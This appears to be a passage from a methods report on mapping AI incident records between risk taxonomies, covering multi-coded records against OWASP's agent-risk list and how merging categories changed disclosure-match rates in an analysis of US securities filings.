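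Kumar and colleagues mapped each record in their registry to OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, based on the evidence in that record, instead of translating whole categories. The 451 records within the list's scope received 964 codes, and 350 of them have more than one. Adding up the category totals would therefore count the average record more than twice. The registry lists the dominant code first, so a researcher can count each record once by using only that code, but coders may disagree about which code is dominant.

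Another option is to merge categories until both schemes fit. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much this can change a result. They checked whether companies' US securities filings disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents. They found no matching disclosure, before or after the event, for 50 per cent of the incidents when they used 24 types of risk, and for 42 per cent when they used seven broad domains. For disinformation and other harms to society, the share dropped from 98 to 58 per cent, because a filing that mentioned a different risk in the same domain counted as a match. Organisations that merge categories should therefore keep the original labels beside the translated ones, so that others can repeat the analysis with the finer categories.
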